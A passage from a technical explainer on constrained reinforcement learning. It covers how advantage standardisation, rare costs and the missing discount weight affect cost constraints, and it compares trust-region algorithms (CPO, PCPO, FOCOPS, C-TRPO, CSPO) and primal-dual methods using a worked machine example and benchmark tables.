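Advantages compare the actions in a state with one another and contain no information about the overall level of the cost. Suppose the machine also wears out, which adds 1 to the cost of every step. V_C then rises by 10 in both states and J_C rises from 2 to 12, far above the limit, but the advantages and g_C do not change.

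Algorithms therefore include the level of J_C as a separate term. In each update, Achiam and colleagues add the effect of the advantages to the current policy's J_C and constrain the sum. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shift the reward and cost advantages in each batch so that both average zero, and include the remaining margin separately as (1 − γ)(d − J_C). They also warn that inaccurate cost estimates can lead to infeasible policies. With 100 runs of the machine, the standard error of J_C is about 0.067, so a policy with a true cost of 2.05 would appear feasible in almost a quarter of batches.

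### How rescaling changes the multiplier

Many programs standardise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. In an ordinary MDP, this changes only the length of the step for that batch. In a constrained MDP, it can also change how heavily the cost is weighted relative to the reward.

If the program standardises reward and cost advantages separately and then subtracts λ times one from the other, it divides the reward part by σ_R and the cost part by σ_C, their standard deviations. In the original units, the price is then

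λ σ_R / σ_C.

For the machine, the exact reward advantages are 11/9 times the cost advantages, so standardising makes the two sets identical. The update then changes sign at λ = 1, although the true break-even value is still 11/9. The distortion is much larger for a rare cost. If one run in a batch of 100 has a cost of 1 and the rest have none, the standard deviation of the cost is about 0.1. With a reward standard deviation of 5, setting λ to 1 weighs one unit of cost as heavily as about 50 units of reward. A learned multiplier can compensate if σ_R and σ_C stay steady, but both change from batch to batch, and λ no longer shows how much reward offsets one unit of cost.

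In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend standardising rewards and costs separately. They study GRPO, which trains language models and other large models by comparing several outputs for the same prompt instead of using a critic. They prove that if r − λc is formed first and then standardised, each part's weight depends on the standard deviation of the mixture, so changing the multiplier for one constraint also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. In their experiments on a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning, policies trained with separate standardising met the constraints more reliably, with equal or better task performance.

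Their argument defines the weights relative to the standardised parts. Within a group of outputs, mixing reward and cost before standardising is more faithful to the original Lagrangian, because it divides both by the same number and leaves λ intact. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not preserve the original objective exactly. Their training is steadier, but λ no longer gives the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. That is reasonable if the multiplier is only needed to make the policy meet the threshold.

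Another drawback of standardising the mixture is that it inflates small advantages near the optimum. At λ = 1, the machine's combined advantages are 0.036 for fast and −0.044 for slow, and at λ = 1.2 they are ten times smaller. After standardising over the steps in S, both pairs become 0.89 and −1.12. The policy therefore gets the same push towards fast for every λ below 11/9, and the same push towards slow for every λ above it. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a related effect in unconstrained training on mathematics problems, where standardising inflated the small advantages that remained as the policy improved. Removing the standardisation left the training reward about the same and improved results on held-out validation problems.

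The scale can also vary within a run. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) points out that a total over the remaining steps usually varies less near the end, because fewer terms are left. If the costs of 100 steps are independent and equally variable, the total from the first step has ten times the standard deviation of the total from the last. The paper standardises the advantages separately at each time step, with a lower limit on the divisor so that they cannot grow without bound. This gives late steps more weight relative to early ones, but it also changes the direction of the gradient.

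Rescaling the reward and cost gradients by the same factor is safe because it preserves the trade-off between them. When a constraint takes a long time to satisfy, its multiplier can become so large that the updates destabilise training. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore makes the weights on the reward and the costs sum to 1. At λ = 11/9, the weights are 0.45 on reward and 0.55 on cost. At λ = 50, this normalisation shrinks the machine's combined gradient from −140 to −2.75.

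### Rare costs

Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in an accident with a cost of 1, and the learner collects 100 runs per update. The probability that a batch contains no accident is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. In about nine batches out of ten, the estimated cost and the Monte Carlo estimate of g_C are therefore both zero, and the update is based only on reward.

In the remaining batches, the estimated accident rate is at least 1 in 100, ten times the true rate. If the limit is 2 in 1,000, the policy is well within it, but a single accident in a batch puts the estimate at five times the limit. The estimates are correct on average, but no single batch gives one close to the true rate. A batch needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of containing an accident, and about 100,000 runs to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its true value.

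A cost critic helps because it retains information from earlier batches. If it has learned that a state is dangerous, an action that leads there has a positive TD error even when no accident follows. But the critic learned from the same scarce accidents, so it may be wrong about states where few have occurred.

In the robot navigation tasks of Wagner and colleagues, the cost is 1 when the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise, so the learner gets no information from a near miss. None of the eleven algorithms they compared came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this shortfall partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, which affect every method. An engineer could give the learner more information by assigning a small cost to coming close to a hazard, but the threshold would then limit near misses and contact together, instead of contact alone.

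### The missing discount weight

Implementations often omit the factor γᵗ in step 3 of the algorithm. They commonly store all the time steps in a buffer and sample them uniformly, so a late step counts as much as the first. The advantages still discount later costs, but the sampled steps no longer follow the discounted occupancy measure that the theorem requires.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the weight, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission. Nota and Thomas also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. If it were, the derivative of its first component with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to the first parameter. In a small example with two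 decisions, these derivatives differ for every γ below 1.

In another of their examples, omitting the weight leads to the worst policy for both the discounted and the undiscounted total. The same parameter controls every decision. Always choosing action A brings rewards of 1, −2 and 100, and always choosing B brings −1, 2 and −100. With γ = 0, the discounted objective counts only the first reward, so its gradient favours A. Without the weight, the update also counts the immediate reward of the second decision, where B's advantage is twice A's advantage in the first. It ignores the final reward because γ = 0 removes it from the value of earlier actions. The policy therefore moves towards always choosing B.

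This problem does not arise for the machine, because it has a choice only in S and equal weighting therefore multiplies g_R and g_C by the same factor. But suppose that one throttle setting applies throughout a run, and that raising it reduces the cost at step 0 by 1 unit and increases the cost at step 50 by 2. With γ = 0.9, the true derivative of J_C is −1 + 2 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ −0.99. Equal weighting gives +1, so a learner trying to reduce the cost would lower the throttle and increase J_C. The estimate of J_C − d still uses the discounted sum, so the multiplier and the policy would respond to different quantities.

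How much this matters depends on the environment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the difference between the two directions, once both are on the same scale, shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. The difference is also smaller when the starting state soon stops affecting the process. In the machine example, the starting state has little effect after a few steps, so the discounted share of time in S (0.80) is close to the long-run share (0.78).

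Restoring the weight γᵗ reduces the information each run provides, because later steps count for little. At γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of only 0.007, and a run of 1,000 steps provides about as much information as 200 equally weighted steps. Wang and colleagues compared the versions with and without the weight on three small control tasks, using neural-network policies. The version without the weight sometimes learned faster at lower discount factors, though not always, and the two became more alike as γ approached 1. Wang and colleagues also describe alternatives to multiplying by γᵗ, such as training a second network to estimate the right weight for each state.

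For policies stored as a table, the uncorrected update provably still reaches the best reward in ordinary MDPs. This result applies to a CMDP only while λ is fixed. The constrained optimum usually depends on the starting distribution, so the weights help determine which policy is best.

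## How do trust-region methods keep each policy update within the limit?

The gradients of J_R and J_C give the direction of the next update but not its length. If the step is too long, the new policy may exceed the cost limit, and the violation shows up only after the policy is run. Trust-region methods therefore predict the new policy's cost from runs of the old one, and restrict the update to policies close enough to the old one for the prediction to be reasonably accurate.

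### The difference between two policies

Let π be the old policy, with cost values V_C, and let π′ be the new one. Take a run of the new policy and calculate the TD error at each step using the old policy's values: c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t). When we discount these errors and add them up, every value except the first cancels, which leaves the run's discounted cost minus V_C(s₀). On average, this is J_C(π′) − J_C(π). The average TD error after action a in state s is the old policy's advantage A_C(s, a), so

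J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) E_{ν′}[ A_C(s, a) ]

where the states and actions follow ν′, the occupancy measure of the new policy. Sham Kakade and John Langford published this performance difference identity in 2002.

For the machine at p = 5/9, the advantages are −0.2 for slow and 0.16 for fast. If p rises to 0.6, the average advantage in S is 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016. Under the new policy, the machine makes 7.87 discounted visits to S, so J_C rises by 7.87 × 0.016 = 0.126.

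The learner doesn't know the figure of 7.87, because it has never run the new policy. Achiam and colleagues replace the new policy's state distribution with the old one's, which gives a surrogate for the new cost:

J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E_ν[ (π′(a | s)/π(a | s)) A_C(s, a) ]

The ratio reweights the recorded actions to match the new policy, so a fast step counts 0.6/0.556 = 1.08 times and a slow step 0.9 times. The old policy makes 8 visits to S, so the surrogate predicts a rise of 8 × 0.016 = 0.128.

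The surrogate has the same value and gradient as J_C at the old policy. For the machine, it is the tangent to the curve J_C = 4.5p/(1 + 0.45p) at that policy. This curve bends downwards, so the surrogate never underestimates the cost.

In some models, the surrogate underestimates the cost of a policy update. Suppose an accident happens only if an operator first leaves a guard open and then runs the machine fast, each with probability 0.1. Raising both probabilities to 0.2 raises the accident rate from 0.01 to 0.04. Without discounting, the surrogate predicts only 0.03. It includes the separate effect of each change but doesn't account for the operator now reaching the second decision with the guard open twice as often.

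### How wrong the surrogate can be

The surrogate's error comes entirely from the difference between the two state distributions. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the sum over states of the absolute difference between the distributions.

Achiam and colleagues bound this difference by how much the policies differ in their actions. The total variation distance D_TV in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, which for the machine in S is just the change in p. They prove that the state distributions differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV over the states the old policy visits. Combining the two steps gives

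error ≤ (2γε/(1 − γ)²) E_ν[ D_TV ].

Starting from p = 5/9, the machine gives these figures:

| New p | True rise in J_C | Surrogate's prediction | Error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 10.24 |

For the small change, the allowance is about 50 times the actual error. For the large change, the allowance is useless because no policy's cumulative cost can exceed 10. Most of the slack comes from the bound on the state distributions. At p = 1 this bound is 6.4, although two probability distributions cannot differ by more than 2 in total. The proof covers cases where changed actions alter every later state, but this machine is back in S one step after a jam.

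Trust-region methods usually measure the distance between policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π′/π) under the new policy. D_TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the average KL divergence is at most δ and the surrogate is at most d, the new policy therefore satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

The bound diverges as γ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for the long-run average cost. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives separate bounds for that case and uses them to build a similar algorithm, ACPO.

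### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, maximises a surrogate for the reward while keeping the cost surrogate within d and the average KL divergence within δ. Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so they approximate the reward and cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic. If x is the change in the policy's parameters, the problem becomes

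maximise g_R · x
subject to J_C(π) + g_C · x ≤ d and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

H, the Fisher information matrix, describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. The problem has one multiplier for each constraint, λ for the cost and η for the trust region, and the solution is

x = (1/η) H⁻¹ (g_R − λg_C).

With a single cost limit, a formula gives both multipliers. CPO calculates λ afresh for every update, whereas a primal-dual method adjusts λ from its value in the previous update. H is too large to invert when the network has thousands of parameters, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g_R and H⁻¹g_C by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with vectors.

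Suppose the machine has p = 0.5, where J_C is 1.837 and its gradient is 3.00. The cost limit allows p to rise by 0.163/3.00 = 0.054. With δ = 0.01, the trust region would allow a rise of 0.078, so the cost limit determines the step size. The new policy has p = 0.554 and a true cost of 1.997.

The linear and quadratic models are only approximations, so CPO finishes with a line search. It shortens the proposed step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, both estimated from the recorded runs, are within their limits.

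If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region meets it, CPO takes the step that reduces the cost most, regardless of reward. Starting from p = 0.9, where J_C is 2.88, five of these recovery steps take p to 0.850, 0.790, 0.723, 0.650 and 0.574. A sixth, ordinary update then takes it to 0.555. Even with exact gradients, the machine is over its limit until that sixth update.

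Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin called cost shaping. A second network predicts the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost. The shaped cost is never lower than the real one, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it. Shaping also gives the learner a signal before the robot becomes unsafe, which helps when costs are rare.

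### What the guarantee covers

The theory also supports a stricter update than CPO's, one that includes the error allowance in the cost constraint. If the starting policy is feasible and the values are exact, this update always stays within the limit and never reduces the reward. But its steps are shorter. The machine's policy could move only from p = 0.5 to about 0.534. Achiam and colleagues replaced the allowance with a trust region because they expected the steps to be too small in practice, especially with discount factors close to 1.

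CPO's ideal update may exceed the limit by up to √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)². This excess does not accumulate, because each update starts from a new measurement of J_C. But the bound can be very large. With the values used in CPO's experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, it is about 5,600ε. If no step costs more than 1, the cumulative cost can't exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.035.

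The implemented algorithm does not have even this guarantee. The line search checks estimates of the surrogate, not the new policy's true cost, and the bound doesn't cover recovery steps. Noise matters most at the limit. If CPO is set to reach an estimated cost of exactly 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of its updates will produce a policy slightly over the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy cost advantages and to the constraint having no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit. *ProSh* (2025) notes that trust-region methods cannot formally guarantee a safe update even late in training.

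### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a circle but must stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and must avoid bombs. They trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks and a simple humanoid on Circle, with five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the others. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 in Point-Gather to 10 in the ant and humanoid Circle tasks.

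"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region and line search, but raised or lowered λ in proportion to J_C − d after each update. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task and kept it close. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit, but often overshot or overcorrected before that. In Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

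Except in Point-Gather, the learning curves show the shaped cost, which is what CPO constrains. In a separate comparison on the real cost, shaping almost completely corrected for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO nearly met the limit even without shaping.

They also trained policies with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced policies that maximised reward at very high cost, while with a penalty of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward. The machine's best policy also switches abruptly, at a penalty of 11/9.

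For the ant and the humanoid, the GAE parameter κ for the cost had to be below 1, because at κ = 1 the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. The experiments used κ = 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well. They showed that a neural-network policy could follow a cost limit closely during training, but they covered only five combinations of robot and task and compared the algorithm with only one primal-dual rule, which had a fixed learning rate for λ.

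### Projecting back onto the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The first improves the reward within the trust region and ignores the cost. The second moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearised cost limit, measuring distance by KL divergence or directly between the parameters.

From p = 0.5, the reward step raises p to 0.578 and the projection lowers it to 0.554, the same value as under CPO. From p = 0.9, PCPO raises p to 0.950 and then projects it down to 0.513, where the true cost is 1.88. This brings the cost back within the limit in one update instead of six, because the projection is allowed to leave the trust region. However, a long projection uses the straight-line approximation far from where it is accurate, which increases the worst-case bound. For this update, the δ in the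 bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.60, so the allowance becomes nearly eight times as large for the same ε.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two of the 2017 robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods.

### Updates without the Fisher matrix

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS), first solve CPO's problem as if the policy could be any set of action probabilities, not just those a particular network can produce. The best update then has a simple form:

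π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp[ (A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / η ]

The policy π* makes an action more likely if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage. A smaller η gives a larger change. For the machine at p = 5/9 with λ = 1, the new p is 0.575 if η = 1 and 0.736 if η = 0.1. With λ = 11/9, p does not change. FOCOPS then trains the network towards π* by ordinary gradient descent, skipping states where the network has already moved too far from the old policy. This avoids the errors that CPO introduces through its linear and quadratic approximations and its indirect inversion of H.

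CPO's worst-case bound also applies to π* if the multipliers are exact. Calculating them is impractical in large problems, so Zhang and colleagues choose a fixed η by trial and error and adjust λ a little after each batch according to J_C − d. As in a primal-dual method, λ can lag behind the cost. The network also only approximates π*, so the bound does not strictly apply to the policy the robot runs.

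Another mismatch between theory and practice is that CPO's bound assumes exact advantages, but implementations use GAE, which is biased when κ is below 1 and the critic is wrong. CUP (2022) addresses this mismatch. According to Wagner and colleagues, it builds its reward and cost surrogates from performance bounds that include GAE, then projects each update onto the policies that meet the surrogate limit.

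### A barrier in the objective

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO, 2020) keeps the policy away from the limit by adding a logarithmic barrier to the reward. In its simplest form, the learner maximises

J_R + w log(d − J_C).

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. It also shifts the optimum. For the machine, the best policy keeps J_C 9w/11 below the limit and loses exactly w in reward. With w = 0.1, J_C is 1.92 and J_R is 12.34 instead of 12.44. A smaller w reduces the loss but makes the barrier steeper near the limit, where errors in J_C matter most. The logarithm is also undefined for a policy already over the limit, so IPO has to start from a feasible policy, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note in *CSPO*. They add that IPO gives suboptimal policies in practice.

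### A barrier in the trust region

Milosevic and colleagues put the barrier in the trust region instead, so that it restricts the steps without changing which policy is best. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a term to the KL divergence that depends on the slack, the amount by which the cost is below the limit. If the old slack is u and the new slack is u′, the term they use is β times

u log(u/u′) − u + u′

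which grows without limit as u′ approaches zero. A trust region of any finite size then contains only policies that meet the limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in the continuous-time limit of very small steps and with exact gradients, a policy that starts strictly within the limit never leaves it and converges to the best feasible reward. The proof requires a policy class rich enough to represent every policy.

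The implemented algorithm can't calculate the new policy's slack, u′, because that would require the policy's true cost. Instead, it predicts u′ with CPO's cost surrogate and swaps the roles of the old and new policies. With the chosen barrier, the swapped term is u′ log(u′/u) − u′ + u, which rises only to u as the predicted slack approaches zero. The algorithm treats the term as infinite when the predicted slack is negative. The trust region can therefore extend to where the predicted cost equals the limit, and a prediction error can put the policy's true cost over the limit.

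Even so, C-TRPO takes more cautious steps than CPO. From p = 0.5, with δ = 0.01 and β = 1, its trust region ends at about p = 0.542, compared with 0.554 for CPO. Both figures are calculated with cumulative costs multiplied by 1 − γ. If the policy breaks the limit, C-TRPO reduces the cost to at most 80 per cent of the limit, or 1.6 for the machine, before optimizing reward again.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, using 10 million steps and five seeds. Besides the final reward and cost, they measured cost regret: the excess cost over the limit, added up over all training iterations. The results for the trust-region family on one locomotion task and one navigation task were:

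| Method | Ant Velocity: reward | Final cost | Cost regret | Point Goal: reward | Final cost | Cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 |
| PCPO | 1,710 | 17.7 | 251 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 2,674 |
| FOCOPS | 2,942 | 28.1 | 2,258 | 17.6 | 33.7 | 5,918 |
| CUP | 3,092 | 25.1 | 3,161 | 22.4 | 45.2 | 11,716 |
| C-TRPO | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 |

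On Ant Velocity, C-TRPO matched CPO's return with less than a fifth of the cost regret. On Point Goal, the two performed almost the same, and both ended with costs above 25, the benchmark's usual limit. C-TRPO had lower cost regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks, with the largest reductions in locomotion. Milosevic and colleagues also tested CPO with the 80 per cent recovery rule. The rule helped, but C-TRPO without it still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier accounts for much of the improvement.

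### When the limit is zero

A limit of zero is difficult for CPO and C-TRPO because they spend most of their updates in recovery. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this makes the best policy unreachable. A robot can enter a room or stay outside. Inside, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other has a cost. The best policy enters and always takes the rewarded action. But a robot that sometimes takes the costly action is over the limit, so CPO only reduces cost and never makes entering more likely, because that would raise the cost. If the robot initially enters with probability 0.3, it can never earn more than 30 per cent of the best possible reward.

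With a safety bias below 1, SB-TRPO lets the robot learn to behave safely inside the room without first learning to avoid the room. A bias of 1 requires the full cost reduction and gives the same update as CPO. In models with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version of SB-TRPO provably converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward at that cost.

With the limit set to zero on a harder version of Point Goal, CPO completed 86 per cent of episodes without cost, but its average reward was −1.5. The corresponding figures were 88 per cent and −2.5 for C-TRPO, and 68 per cent and 2.4 for SB-TRPO. A zero limit does not always keep CPO's reward low, though. On Hopper Velocity, CPO earned about as much reward as SB-TRPO (880 against 860) and incurred no cost.

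Raising the cost limit to 15 for the other methods did not solve the problem either. Wagner and colleagues found that these methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward, and gained only modest rewards on the harder ones.

### Scaling the correction to the slope

Belouadah and colleagues' Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), from June 2026, applies a similar projection idea to a primal-dual method. If a policy exceeds the limit by v, and the cost gradient has length ‖g_C‖, the shortest step back to the linearised limit has length v/‖g_C‖. The same violation therefore needs a long step where the cost changes slowly and a short one where it changes quickly. CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the policy is over the limit:

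effective multiplier = λ + αv/‖g_C‖²

where α, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. Within the limit, the correction is zero, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

For the machine at p = 0.9, v is 0.88 and ‖g_C‖ is 2.28. CSPO multiplies the reward part of the objective by 1 − γ, which reduces the break-even multiplier from 11/9 to 0.122. With α = 0.85, the correction is 0.144, so the policy starts to slow down even if λ is zero. With α = 0.3, it is 0.051, and λ has to make up the difference. But the correction does not depend on the size of the rewards. If all rewards doubled, the break-even multiplier would be 0.244, and neither value of α would be enough without λ.

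CSPO needs no Fisher matrix and no projection, only one extra gradient calculation per update. Its theory shows that the policy and multiplier approach a point where no small change helps, but it does not guarantee that every policy during training is feasible. Belouadah and colleagues tested it on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives the average reward late in training, with the cost in brackets:

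| Task | IPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 (26.6) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,749 (15.3) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 186 (27.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 45 (25.6) | 68 (16.5) | 91 (4.8) |
| Car Button | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| Car Goal | 27.4 (27.1) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.1 (24.0) |
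| Point Button | 7.9 (28.6) | 6.5 (28.9) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Point Goal | 23.4 (27.5) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. C-TRPO exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, even though its ideal trust region contains only feasible policies. On HalfCheetah, however, C-TRPO achieved 37 per cent more reward than CSPO, and FOCOPS 43 per cent more (2,871), both within the limit. The Swimmer result, 91 ± 56, is very uncertain.

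Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so they tuned CSPO somewhat for each type of task. They found that recovery took longer where the cost gradient was steep, averaging 6.2 training epochs on Humanoid, compared with 2.3 where it was flat. They attribute this to the smaller corrections that CSPO makes where the gradient is steep, to avoid overshooting. The method also depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to obtain when costs are rare.

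## Do primal-dual methods end in a single policy that meets the limit?

Unlike CPO, a primal-dual method keeps one multiplier λ throughout training and adjusts it a little after each batch of runs. Every update has two steps:

1. Change the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C.
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

The policy is the "primal" variable and the multiplier λ is the "dual" one. For a fixed λ, the policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can do it. The multiplier step raises λ while the policy's cumulative cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under, which requires only an estimate of J_C. This simplicity has made primal-dual methods a standard baseline. In their basic form, however, they can fail to ever converge to a policy that is both feasible and close to optimal.

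### Why the policy oscillates

Suppose that each policy step finds the best policy for the current λ. For the machine, that is "always fast" when λ is below 11/9 and "always slow" when λ is above it. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 1, the updates are:

| Update | λ | Best policy | J_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | always fast | 3.10 |
| 2 | 1.110 | always fast | 3.10 |
| 3 | 1.221 | always fast | 3.10 |
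| 4 | 1.331 | always slow | 0 |
| 5 | 1.131 | always fast | 3.10 |
| 6 | 1.241 | always slow | 0 |
| 7 | 1.041 | always fast | 3.10 |
| 8 | 1.152 | always fast | 3.10 |
| 9 | 1.262 | always slow | 0 |

From then on, λ stays within about 0.2 of 11/9, but the policy keeps switching. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 11/9, but the policy would still switch. The engineer gets a policy that breaks the limit if training ends after update 8, and one that earns only 10 if it ends after update 9.

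Smaller policy steps replace the jumps with smooth oscillations. Suppose each policy step instead adds 0.01 times the gradient of J_R − λJ_C to p, and the policy and λ updates use the same batch of runs. Near the optimum, J_C and λ then oscillate with a period of about 69 updates. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to 2. λ is then too high, and the cost falls well below the limit before λ comes down again. The swings grow by about a third each cycle because every step follows a slightly outdated direction.

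Policies can also oscillate under an algorithm that has a convergence theorem. Ding, Zhang, Başar and Jovanović published one such algorithm, the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD), in 2020. Its policy step has the same exponential form as the FOCOPS update. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, ran NPG-PD on a small grid world with a cliff, and its policies oscillated. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to the average of the policies and not to the last one.

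### What a guarantee for the average is worth

The multiplier step explains why the average cost approaches the limit. Each step changes λ by at least η(J_C − d), so the average excess cost over T updates is at most the total rise in λ divided by ηT. In the table's run, λ never gets more than 0.34 above its starting value, so after 1,000 updates the average cost is at most about 0.003 over the limit. The rises of 0.110 and the falls of 0.2 must balance in the long run, so "always fast" makes up 29/45 of the updates. The averages are then J_C = 29/45 × 3.10 = 2 and J_R = 12.44, which match the values of the best feasible policy.

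A mixture policy turns these averages into something deployable by drawing one of the T policies at random and following it for a whole run. For the machine, this is the earlier coin toss before the run, with a probability of 29/45 for "always fast". As before, an engineer who draws once and installs the result will probably get a policy that breaks the limit.

Redrawing the policy before each run restores the average across runs, but the engineer then has to store every policy. Storing 10,000 policies, each a network with a million four-byte parameters, takes 40 gigabytes.

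The engineer can get the right policy by averaging the occupancy measures, but not by averaging the action probabilities. For the machine, averaging the occupancy measures gives p = 5/9, while averaging the action probabilities gives p = 29/45, which has a cost of 2.25. However, averaging the occupancy measures requires knowing how often each policy visits each state, which is practical only in small models.

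### Slowing the multiplier down

An older remedy for oscillation is to change λ much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is nearly optimal for the penalised problem before λ changes noticeably. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) describes Vivek Borkar's 2005 actor-critic algorithm as a primal-dual method of this kind, with updates on different timescales.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, present RCPO, an algorithm with three timescales: the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier λ most slowly. The step sizes for the policy and λ shrink over time. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can still move far enough, and a finite sum of squares, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. The ratio of λ's step to the policy's step must also tend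 to zero. Steps of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for λ at update k meet these conditions. By update 10,000, the policy's step is about 40 times as large as λ's.

RCPO also handles limits that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. The critic learns the discounted value of r − λc, because a Bellman equation exists for it, while the λ update uses the measured average torque. Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a feasible policy, though not necessarily the best one, if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. The machine meets this condition, since the only local minimum of its discounted penalty is "always slow".

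Two-timescale proofs also normally require the best policy to change only slightly when λ does, whereas the machine's best policy jumps at 11/9. Even where such a proof applies, it may be little help in predicting a real training run. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that convergence in the limit can be arbitrarily slow, with oscillation and overshoot at any finite time, and that separate timescales make these methods hard to tune.

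Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25 per cent. Final torque ranged from 15.2 to 26.7 per cent, and three of the six robots ended slightly over the limit. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per unit of torque, Swimmer still exceeded the limit at 32.8 per cent, while HalfCheetah earned no reward (−0.4, against 1,547 with RCPO). No single fixed penalty suited every robot, so a learned multiplier was useful even without converging exactly.

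### Reacting to the current violation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, make λ respond faster instead of more slowly. They treat the multiplier as a control signal, like the power setting of a heater, and the cost limit as the target temperature. In control theory, the usual multiplier step is integral control: λ depends on the accumulated violation, so it reacts late and stays high after the violation has gone. Their PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule adds two terms:

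λ = max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,prev))

Here, I is the running total of J_C − d, kept at zero or above, and J_C,prev is the cost at the previous update. The three constants K set the strength of each term, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary method.

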